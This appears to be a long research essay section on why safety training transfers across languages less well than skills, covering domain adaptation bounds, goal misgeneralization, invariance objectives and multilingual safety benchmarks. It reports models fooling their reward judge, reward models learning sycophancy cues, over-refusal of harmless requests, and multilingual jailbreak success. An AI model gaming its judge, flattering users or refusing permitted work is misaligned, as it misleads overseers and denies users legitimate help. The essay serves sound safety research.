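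The joint optimal error is also hard to know in advance. Measuring it directly requires correct responses in the target language, which the developers lack. Zhao and colleagues note that it is usually intractable to compute for practical sets of rules, and they offer a bound that replaces it with the difference between the correct labels in the two domains. That avoids the computation, but someone still has to know or assume how the labels differ. Most of the bounds compared in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that researchers cannot estimate.

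### Skill and safety in the same formula

The theorem holds whatever the labels mean, so the same inequality applies to deciding whether an exam answer is right and to deciding whether the model should refuse. The bound can therefore give a stronger guarantee for skill than for safety only if at least one of its terms differs between them.

The source error is unlikely to explain the gap, at least for strong models, because they make few mistakes in English on either kind of task. The joint optimal error could differ if good conduct depends more on local circumstances than correct exam answers do. The most obvious difference, though, is that the source domain for skills already includes a mixture of languages, while the source domain for refusals may include only English.

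Ben-David and colleagues also worked out what such a mixture does. If training gives target examples a share α of the total weight, then for any rule the weighted error and the target error differ by at most

(1 − α) · (½ · divergence + joint optimal error)

In the original threshold example, this limit is 0.51 with English data only and 0.26 when the two languages have equal weight. It reaches 0 when all the weight is on the second language, although a small set of examples then makes the error estimate noisy. This formalizes part of the coverage argument, but it applies equally to refusals and exam answers, so it gives no reason to expect a gap once both have the same coverage.

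The bound could also be too loose to show a real difference between skill and safety. It has to hold for every available rule, including the worst one that fits the English data, but training selects a particular rule. "Refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" make the same errors in English, so they have the same bound. Training may tend to find the broad rule for skills and the narrow one for refusals, but the theorem can't show whether it does, because it doesn't describe which rule training selects.

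### What English labels alone cannot guarantee

A better training method might seem able to get around these limits. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no method can do so in general if it sees only labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples. They considered three assumptions:

- the divergence between the domains is small
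- the joint optimal error is small
- any given input has the same correct label in both domains.

The bound implies that the first two assumptions together are enough for successful transfer. The third assumption combined with only one of the others is not enough. For any training method and any amount of data, there is a case that satisfies that pair of assumptions where the method has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the target domain wrong.

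The proof constructs two possible worlds that look identical during training. They have the same labeled source examples and the same unlabeled target inputs, but opposite correct labels in the target domain. Whatever rule the method produces, its target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so its error is at least 1/2 in one of them.

The shared labels don't prevent this. In one of the paper's examples, the source inputs lie at odd-numbered points on a line and all have the label 0. The target inputs lie at the even-numbered points between them and all have the label 1. Threshold rules can hardly separate the two sets, so the divergence is tiny. No point belongs to both sets, so no point has conflicting labels, and the third assumption holds without providing any information about the target.

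The same is true of languages. Almost no Yoruba request is also an English request, so the assumption that identical texts deserve identical responses doesn't help a model respond in Yoruba. The model needs the stronger assumption that requests with the same *meaning* deserve the same response, and it must know enough Yoruba to apply it.

A pretrained model may well have that information. The theorems describe the worst case for a method with no other information connecting the domains, so they don't rule out English safety training working in Yoruba. They imply that any such success depends partly on information the model already had about how the languages correspond. The theorems are therefore compatible with the pointer argument from Kumar's list.

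Developers sometimes try to compensate for a shift by giving extra weight to source examples that resemble the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives two tasks that show the risk. Reweighting reduces the target error from 1 to nearly 0 in one task but raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the other, and the developer can't tell from the training data which task they have. Under more favorable conditions, though, unlabeled target examples can reduce the number of labeled source examples a method needs, as Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*.

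### Changed inputs, changed frequencies and changed answers

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) distinguishes three ways in which a target domain can differ from its source. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct response to each input stays the same. In *prior shift*, or label shift, the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class look the same. In *concept shift*, the correct response to the same input changes.

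Faithful translation is a covariate shift in the text, but it can be a concept shift in the model's internal score. In the threshold example, an English request with a score of 1.5 has a 12% chance of being harmful, while a request in the second language with the same score has a 95% chance. The right response to a score of 1.5 therefore reverses, even though translation doesn't change the right response to any text. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) note more generally in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that covariate shift may no longer hold once a model has transformed its inputs.

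A change in how often harmful requests occur can hide a safety failure. Suppose only 1% of requests in the second language are harmful. With the threshold at 2, the model still answers half of them, but its total error is only 0.6% because it handles nearly all the harmless requests correctly. The threshold that minimizes total error is also about 2.0, so a developer who looked only at total error would see no reason to change it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues bound the difference in error between domains with one term for changed class frequencies and another for changed error rates within each class. This is another reason to report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

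Concept shift is harder to deal with. Kouw and Loog point out that researchers need labeled examples from both domains to estimate it. Concept shift also changes what good transfer means, because a model that carried its English standards over perfectly would sometimes give the wrong response.

Culturally specific harms are an example. Tasawong and colleagues had annotators from Southeast Asian countries judge requests by local norms and regulations. One request was for a blog post telling people in Myanmar that it is acceptable to criticize Buddhism. The annotators considered this harmful, but the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 8B did not flag it. The classifier did flag another request that the annotators considered fine, for a newsletter proposing that people may touch Buddhist monks without permission.

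Across the classifiers in the study, switching from English to a Southeast Asian language lowered the average score for classifying prompts by about 6 points. Switching from general harms to requests that depend on local norms lowered it by about 36 points, even when the requests were in English. Some of this larger drop may come from the scoring, because the local-norms set has more borderline prompts, which the researchers counted as safe, and this kind of score tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. But the rarity of harmful items can't explain the whole drop, since scores for classifying responses also fell by about 21 points, and there the researchers counted borderline cases as harmful.

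Translated tests can miss such harms, as the "banana" example showed, and can also contain wrong labels. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes evidence that some harms change meaning in translation. If so, a translated test may mark a response as wrong when it is appropriate in the new language. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead builds its tests around individual countries. For each country, it includes 450 prompts that try to elicit locally specific harms and 100 ordinary tasks that contain a local sensitivity the model should notice.

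Sometimes there is no single correct response that could transfer. Annotators in Tasawong and colleagues' study disagreed more about cultural material than about general harms. For example, some considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe and others unsafe. Insulting the family has legal consequences in Thailand, but criticizing it is not illegal.

Even where local standards are clearer, a model needs to know them. The researchers told three general-purpose models to take the relevant country's norms into account when judging prompts. The score of Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B, whose pretraining included a lot of Southeast Asian text, rose by 7.3 points in the local languages. The scores of Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-4o fell by 2.7 and 1.5 points.

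## Training for invariance and its limits

The Ben-David bound is the same for "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" because the two rules make the same errors in English. Developers can distinguish the rules by training in several *environments*, domains in which the intended rule holds but incidental features vary. If half the safety examples were in French, the English-only rule would fail on them and training would move the model away from it. A rule that has held through many such changes is more likely to hold through the next one, provided that change is similar.

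### Agents that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Here the goal seems to have been "move right". When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

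A program generated the training levels and varied them in most respects, so agents could not succeed by memorizing a few layouts. But because the coin was always in the same place, training could penalize an agent for jumping badly on any level but never for ignoring the coin.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and more randomization reduced it further. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coins appeared only in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent still learned to collect coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. A simulated mouse trained to find cheese near one corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

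Success rates in these tests can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin, because an agent that only runs right will sometimes hit it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with ordinary training got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few unusual levels may not be enough to teach an agent the true goal. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of training levels distinguish the true goal from a substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute can then have an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.01 of it, it can produce this agent. The paper's theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

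In experiments on three maze games, agents were trained with varying shares of levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one. In two games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Their remedy was to concentrate training on levels where the agent has high *regret*, the shortfall between its reward and the best achievable reward:

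minimize over agents, the maximum over mixtures of levels, of expected regret

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so those levels come up more often. An agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the levels. Practical versions only approximate the objective. The most advanced one worked in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on a program that calculated the best achievable reward exactly. When it had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

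The method also assumes that developers can generate the distinguishing cases and reward the right behavior in them. In safety training, they can translate prompts into Yoruba, but they may not be able to grade the answers as reliably as English ones.

### Four objectives

Besides changing the training data, as moving the coin does, researchers have tried changing what training optimizes. Let Rₑ(f) be the average error of rule f in environment e. Ordinary training minimizes the average error of f over all the training data. The alternatives below sometimes split f into φ, which turns an input into internal features, and w, which turns those features into a response.

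*Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, which Lopez-Paz (2026) explains in *Against All Likelihood*, penalizes features whose best use changes between environments:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ), subject to w being the best choice for φ in every training environment

*Risk extrapolation* penalizes differences in error between environments, with λ setting the strength of the penalty:

minimize [average of Rₑ(f)] + λ · [variance of Rₑ(f)]

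*Worst-group training* penalizes only the error in whichever environment the rule handles worst:

minimize over f, the maximum over e, of Rₑ(f)

*Adversarial feature matching* penalizes features that reveal which domain an input came from. It adds a second network, d, that tries to guess the domain from the features:

minimize over φ and w, and maximize over d: R_source(w∘φ) − μ · [error of d]

The second network learns to guess better while the first learns features that make guessing harder. The weight on this adversarial training is μ. Feature matching needs no labels in the target domain, but the other three objectives need labels in every training environment.

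These three can favor quite different rules, even on a tiny problem. Lopez-Paz uses an example in which the task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance e²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance e²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The best weight for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in every environment, but the best weight for X₂ alone is e²/(e² + ½), which changes with the environment. IRM therefore keeps X₁ and discards X₂.

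The table compares the objectives for two training environments, with e² equal to 1 and 4. The last column gives the error in a new environment where e² is 1 and X₂ follows −Y instead of Y.

| Objective | Prediction of Y | Average squared error in training | Squared error after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.29·X₁ + 0.71·X₂ | 0.71 | 5.5 |
| Worst-group training | 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ | 0.74 | 6.4 |
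| Risk extrapolation, very large λ | X₂ | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| IRM | X₁ | 2.5 | 1.0 |

IRM has the highest error in training and the lowest after the reversal. Risk extrapolation selects the X₂ rule because its error is 1 in both training environments, while the X₁ rule's error rises from 1 to 4.

A different change would reverse the ranking. If e² rose to 100 and X₂ still followed Y, the IRM rule would have an error of 100 and the X₂ rule an error of 1. Which rule is better depends on what changes next, which can't be inferred from the training environments.

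### Matched features with opposite answers

The Ben-David bound motivates feature matching, because keeping the source error small and making the domains indistinguishable brings two of the bound's three terms near zero. Zhao and colleagues built their one-dimensional counterexample to show how badly this approach can fail. In the version below, the source is English, the target is Yoruba, and each request is a single number.

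1. English requests are spread evenly between −1 and 0. The model should refuse those above −½.
2. Yoruba requests are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The model should refuse those below 3/2.
3. The rule "refuse anything between −½ and 3/2" makes no errors in either language.
4. Now let the features add 1 to every English request and subtract 1 from every Yoruba request. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no classifier can tell them apart.
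5. After this step, the model should refuse English requests above ½ and Yoruba requests below ½.

At any point between 0 and 1, the correct responses in the two languages are opposite, so a rule that gives the same response in both is right in one and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore always sum to 100%, and lowering one raises the other. For example, refusing above ½ gives an error rate of 0% in English and 100% in Yoruba, while refusing everything gives 50% in each.

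The bound still holds, because the joint optimal error has risen from 0 to 1. But developers without Yoruba labels can't measure that error, so they would see only a perfect English score and perfectly matched features.

The equivalent failure in a language model would be to match harmful English requests with harmless Yoruba ones. A pretrained model is unlikely to swap the categories completely, since it probably represents a sentence and its translation similarly. But the matching objective doesn't prevent the swap, because it compares whole collections of requests without information about which ones correspond. Translated pairs would supply that information.

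Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit that applies when the correct responses have different frequencies in the two domains:

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (D_labels − D_features)²

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The inequality holds when D_labels is at least as large as D_features. Suppose half of the English safety prompts are harmful but only 1% of Yoruba requests are. Then D_labels is about 0.53. If the features match perfectly, D_features is 0 and the two errors must sum to at least 0.14.

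A more direct argument gives a stronger result here. When the features have the same distribution in both languages, any rule based on them refuses the same share q of requests in both. The English error is at least |q − 0.5| and the Yoruba error is at least |q − 0.01|, so the errors sum to at least 0.49. A model that correctly refused half of the English requests would also refuse half of the Yoruba requests, nearly all of which are harmless.

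Equal frequencies don't guarantee success either. In the counterexample, the model should refuse exactly half of the requests in each language, so the lower bound is 0, but the errors still sum to 1.

Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they used feature matching to transfer digit recognition between three image sets with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the target images rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then gradually declined even though accuracy on the source images kept improving.

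### The number of environments

More environments can expose more false cues, but the number required may be large. In 2021, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved that, for a linear model, IRM needs more training environments than there are independent incidental features.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can rely on a combination of incidental cues when there are too few training environments. Suppose harmful requests tend to have more alarming vocabulary and a more demanding tone. In one environment, they score 3 points higher than harmless requests on vocabulary and 1 point higher on tone. In another, the differences are 1 and 3. Neither cue is stable, but their sum differs by 4 points in both environments. If the noise is also the same, IRM can't distinguish this sum from a real sign of harm. In a third environment, the differences might be −2 and −1, so harmful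 requests would have the lower sum. Training on that environment too would show that the sum is unreliable. With 10 such cues, developers would need 11 environments.

The problem is even harder for nonlinear models, which include all modern language models. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a nonlinear rule can very nearly satisfy IRM in training and still fail badly when the test data differ enough from the training data.

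Two of IRM's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, built DomainBed, a 2021 collection of image-classification tests, to compare methods under the same conditions. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training was hard to beat. In 2026, Lopez-Paz still described the evidence that IRM improves on ordinary training as limited. He blamed the difficulty of the optimization and the small amount of information in a single label.

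He thinks language models may offer a way around the second problem, because their written reasoning can reveal which cues they used. He suggests asking a model the same question in several contexts and having it extract what the answers share. He gives no experimental results for this proposal. He also notes that any errors found throughout the model's training corpus would still be present in every context.

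Lopez-Paz also discusses the main argument against special methods, which is that with enough data, a model would see every correlation in every environment, and ordinary training would be sufficient. If the coverage argument is right, pretraining comes much closer to providing that much data for skills than safety fine-tuning does for refusals.

### Safety across different forms of a request

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to safety. Its environments are different forms of the same request. Some forms, called anchors, have answers that a simple program can check, such as multiple-choice questions. The others are open-ended, and for safety these include common jailbreak templates, which wrap a harmful request in wording meant to make the model comply. During training, another language model judges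 the open-ended answers, and the model being trained may learn to fool it.

This difference in reliability is a problem for risk extrapolation. Suppose the error is 0.1 on the anchors and 0.5 on the open-ended forms. The average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04, so with λ set to 5 the objective is 0.5. If only the anchor error changes, rising to 0.3, the average rises to 0.4 but the variance falls to 0.01, and the objective improves to 0.45. Training can therefore lower its objective by making the model worse at the questions it had been answering well. Wang, Yao and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this can happen once λ exceeds 1 divided by the gap in error, a threshold of 2.5 in this example.

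Their alternative, Anchor Invariance Regularization or AIR, uses this penalty:

Σ over open-ended forms c of (R_c − R_anchor)²

The method treats R_anchor as a fixed number when calculating how to change the model, so the penalty doesn't directly push the model to give worse anchor answers. The penalty applies in both directions, so it also pushes against open-ended answers that receive suspiciously high rewards. That helps when the model has fooled the judge, but it could hold back real improvement.

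The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of safety prompts, moral dilemmas and mathematics problems. Every method used the same groups of prompts. Different models and procedures generated the prompts for the tests in new contexts. The table shows results with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Figures are percentages, and the last column counts a request only if the model handled every form of it correctly.

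| Training | Safety, familiar contexts | Safety, new contexts | Mathematics, familiar contexts | Mathematics, new contexts | Safety, new contexts, every form correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.9 | 73.0 | 93.8 | 82.3 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with risk extrapolation | 82.2 | 62.3 | 93.0 | 83.2 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5 | 88.2 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 60.8 |

Risk extrapolation made safety worse, as the analysis predicts, and barely affected mathematics, where most answers are easy to check. AIR substantially improved safety in new contexts. The last column is a demanding measure because a model must handle all eight forms in a group correctly to pass. A model with an 85% chance of handling each form correctly would pass only 27% of groups if its errors were independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handled 85.1% of individual safety prompts in new contexts and 26.5% of complete groups.

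These results are unusually useful for comparing skill with alignment because the same model received both kinds of training in parallel. With plain GRPO, safety fell by 24 points between familiar and new contexts, and mathematics fell by 12. With AIR, safety fell by 10 and mathematics by 5. With a second algorithm, GSPO, plain training gave drops of 26 for safety and 6 for mathematics, and adding AIR changed these to 7 and 9. Safety transferred worse than mathematics under plain training, but the objective greatly changed the size of the gap, which disappeared when AIR was added to GSPO.

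The comparison still doesn't equalize coverage, because the model had already practiced mathematics extensively. Without any of this training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the publicly available chat version, scored 81.9% on mathematics and 52.7% on safety in the new contexts.

In a further experiment, Wang, Yao and colleagues replaced the judge of open-ended answers with a program that checked only for phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained with plain GRPO soon earned nearly perfect rewards, but a proper judge rated its answers unsafe. The model trained with AIR also satisfied the program, but its answers became safer according to the proper judge. The reliable signal from the anchors had carried over to the open-ended prompts, where the program's rewards were nearly worthless.

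This is encouraging for the pointer argument, because AIR ties the model's open-ended behavior to its performance on multiple-choice questions, which test whether it can identify a safe answer. However, the paper reports no test of over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds. The new contexts also vary format and framing, which may be easier to handle than a language the model knows poorly.

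### Reward models that ignore irrelevant features

Reward models can learn false cues too, and a language model trained against one will then adopt them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tried to prevent this with *counterfactual invariance*: a response's reward should stay the same if only an irrelevant feature, such as its length, had been different. Developers can rarely observe the same response with only its length changed. The researchers therefore sorted responses into groups by the irrelevant feature and penalized differences in the rewards:

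preference loss + λ · Σ over pairs of groups of MMD(rewards in one group, rewards in the other)

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are.

The researchers tested the method on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of prompts had the phrase in all 50 responses. A penalty across all responses reduced this to 62.64%, and one applied separately to preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 19.78%.

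The lower bound from Zhao and colleagues may explain why the separate penalty worked better. Responses with the phrase really were better 80% of the time, so accurate rewards had to be higher for them on average. A penalty across all responses conflicts with that accuracy, while separate penalties allow it. In tests on film reviews, however, separate penalties cut classification accuracy from 70–78% to 55–69%, while the penalty across all responses raised it to at least 85%.

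Both penalties require developers to name the irrelevant feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the reward model's internal features into two parts, only the first of which determines the reward. A separate network predicts the reward from the second part, and training removes whatever information in that part makes the predictions accurate.

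On unfamiliar dialogue tests, their reward model chose the preferred response 62.3% of the time, compared with 59.7% for a standard one. When the researchers planted a cue by attaching a stock opening phrase mostly to the preferred responses in training, its accuracy on familiar tests fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the standard model. It isn't obvious why the split would make the model so much more robust. If a false cue predicts human preferences, removing it from the unused part may push it into the part that sets the reward.

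### Which differences should not matter

Lopez-Paz suggests that environments for a language model could be different personas, disciplines, framings or languages, but accepts that there is no general recipe for choosing them. When developers treat two situations as environments for the same rule, they decide that the difference between them should not affect the response.

Training for invariance relies on the assumption that the right response stays the same when the framing of a request changes, which is often reasonable. For example, a model should still refuse a request for bomb-making instructions when it comes inside a story about a kindly grandmother. Methods that train a model to respond consistently across languages, or to close the gap in reward between languages, rely on the same assumption.

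In other cases the difference matters. A question about the lethal dose of a common drug may deserve a direct answer on a hospital's internal system but a very different one after the user has mentioned suicide. If developers treated these as two environments and trained for the same response, they would teach the model to ignore the most important information. Local norms create the same problem, as with the request about criticizing Buddhism in Myanmar.

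IRM requires that, once the model knows the relevant features of an input, the correct response not depend on the environment. A model can meet this requirement if the input includes the country or the user's situation, because "apply the local standard" can be the same rule everywhere. If the input leaves out this information, no rule is right in every environment. Lopez-Paz's advice is to "frame your question so its answer matches across situations". In safety training, this means deciding what the model needs to know about a user before deciding what it should refuse.

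Developers sometimes haven't decided exactly what they want a system to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. This is a failure only if the developers meant "line" and not "yellow". Adding levels with red lines to the training would settle the question, but someone would first have to choose which objects to reward.

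Training for invariance favors skills over refusals for reasons beyond coverage. The answer to an arithmetic problem is the same for every user in every country, so almost any variation in the data can serve as another environment. Whether a model should refuse can depend on the context, so fewer variations can be used this way for refusals, and developers have to judge which ones qualify. The advantage should be smallest for requests that are dangerous in any context, so training for invariance has the best chance of making refusals of those requests transfer as well as skills do.

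## Measurements of safety and ability across languages

People already use chatbots in dozens of languages, so researchers can compare refusals and skills across languages without training a model. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach reported that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) reached a similar conclusion and introduced MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts that later studies have reused. In 2024, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that alignment training had mainly improved safety in languages that pretraining covered well. More recent tests cover many more models and have less uniform results.

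### Knowledge and safety scores for the same models

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports average safety and knowledge scores over different sets of languages. The safety tests cover the seven languages named earlier, while MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. The table shows these averages beside the scores Anthropic reports for three other recent models.

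| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Global-MMLU, 42 languages | MILU, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest knowledge scores but, without a system prompt, the lowest rate of harmless responses, so knowing more across many languages doesn't guarantee that a model is safer in them. Language may have little to do with the lower safety score, though. Most of the shortfall compared with Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic also graded these answers strictly, and many that it counted as failures actively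 discouraged drug use.

On the consumer site claude.ai, the model is given a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from Anthropic. With these instructions, the share of responses that assisted the harm fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. The instructions thus prevented most of the harmful responses that remained after training, which fits the argument that a model needs only a pointer to what it has already learned. Because both figures combine results across languages, they don't show whether the instructions work as well in Hindi as in English.

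The overall harmless response rate could also hide a bad result in one language, as Vicuna's average did for Bengali. If the seven languages had equal numbers of prompts and six had a rate of 96%, the seventh would have a rate of about 87%. The knowledge average could hide a larger drop, since 41 languages at 95% and one at 53% would still average 94.0%. The newer Fable 5.2 has a separate knowledge score for Yoruba, which makes such a drop unlikely in that language.

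*HealMed* (2026) gives some evidence about how often OpenAI and Google models refuse legitimate questions, by counting explicit refusals of open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Each model gave 3,600 answers, so if these were split equally among the languages, GPT-4o refused six questions in Swahili and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions across all nine languages, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. On this kind of question, at least, the newer models don't refuse noticeably more often outside English.

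According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B almost never complied with harmful requests, but it also often refused harmless ones in every language, so its low compliance rate is poor evidence of good transfer.

### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in ten languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili), Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

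The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the published results don't show which model had which rate. Both models usually did slightly worse outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The declines also occurred in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, so a shortage of text on the web can't fully explain them.

Some of the more detailed results don't fit a simple ranking of languages:

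- In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category of harm.
- Against attempts to override instructions, at least one model had an acceptability rate of only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.
- On privacy, English was about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below it for the other.
- In Cantonese, the models were as likely to fail only in English as to fail only in Cantonese.

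These gaps are much smaller than the 44-point fall in refusals that Aziz and colleagues measured across 23 languages. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the institutes included some harmless prompts and accepted any safe and relevant answer, not just a refusal. Most of the institutes' languages also have far more text on the web than Yoruba or Khmer. Even so, the large difference between the two models in Kiswahili suggests that a model's training can matter as much as the language.

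### A statistical model of safe responses

A model's raw failure rate on a safety test in Swahili may be high because the model does badly in every language, because the test contains unusually difficult prompts, because models in general do worse in Swahili, or because a few prompts are badly translated. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In this case, language models take the place of students, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

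The researchers tested 16 models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They ran nearly all of them at four settings, which vary how much randomness goes into a response, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which comes to about 1.9 million responses. The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

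where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Four of the quantities carry most of the explanation:

- *Model robustness*, θ, is how safely a configuration responds in general.
- *Prompt hardness*, β, is how difficult it is to respond safely to a prompt in English.
- *Language difficulty*, γ, is how much harder safe responses become for all prompts in a given language.
- The *prompt-specific language gap*, τ, is the additional difficulty of one prompt in one language.

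Of the remaining two, δ raises or lowers a particular model's robustness in a particular language, and α reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all 0.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a robustness of 2.5, a prompt has a hardness of 0, and α is 1. In English, the model responds safely 92% of the time. If Swahili has a language difficulty of 0.3, the rate falls to 90%. If the prompt is also unusually hard in Swahili, with a τ of 1.5, the rate falls to 67%. If the model is also particularly weak in Swahili, with a δ of −1, the rate falls to 43%. Someone who saw only the fall from 92% to 43% couldn't tell how much came from each source.

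The researchers needed a further assumption to separate the difficulty of a language from the gaps of individual prompts. If all 315 prompts became harder in Swahili, the cause could be the language itself or a separate problem with each prompt. They picked 40 prompts whose difficulty changed little between languages and kept τ close to 0 for those. For the rest, they used a statistical prior that pulls most values of τ toward 0 but allows a few to be large. They also refitted the model with each of the other nine languages, instead of English, as the reference. On average, about 55 of the 100 largest gaps were the same for any two reference languages. This overlap is far more than chance would produce, but a list of problem prompts still depends partly on the reference language.

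Prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the fewest resources. After allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to be on prompts about theft, property crime and weapons, while gaps on prompts about discrimination were smaller. Other researchers have found that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones, which may partly explain this difference.

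The models were also less predictable in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on some attempts and complying on others. If a model responds safely to a prompt 90% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. A test that records one answer per prompt can therefore miss a failure that a persistent user would find.

Some results suggest that safety does transfer. When Zhang and colleagues left out one language and predicted its results from the others, their model scored a random safe response higher than a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Much of what determines a refusal is therefore shared across languages. But this measure depends only on the order of the scores. If every prompt became harder to answer safely by the same amount in the omitted language, the order would stay the same while refusals fell.

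Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse requests involving one type of harm tend to refuse the others, and inferred that refusals rely mainly on one shared mechanism. The correlation doesn't establish this, because some developers may train more thoroughly on every type of harm. Identifying the mechanism requires evidence from inside the models.

### Models that failed most often in English

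Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses more often in English than in any of the other nine languages: all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. This is unexpected if English receives most of the safety training, which should usually make models safest in English. On average, the Grok configurations gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the eight Grok configurations that did not reason before answering, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%.

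Poor comprehension does not fully explain why Grok gave fewer unsafe answers in low-resource languages such as Bengali than in English. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. After they corrected for it, the unsafe rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in the low-resource languages. They also read 300 pairs of responses from configurations that were least safe in English. The English responses gave detailed help, while the responses in the low-resource language were short refusals.

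The researchers also tested 53 of the configurations with XSafety, a separate set of prompts. Again 22 were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. Being least safe in English may therefore depend on the combination of model and prompts, not just on how a developer trained the model.

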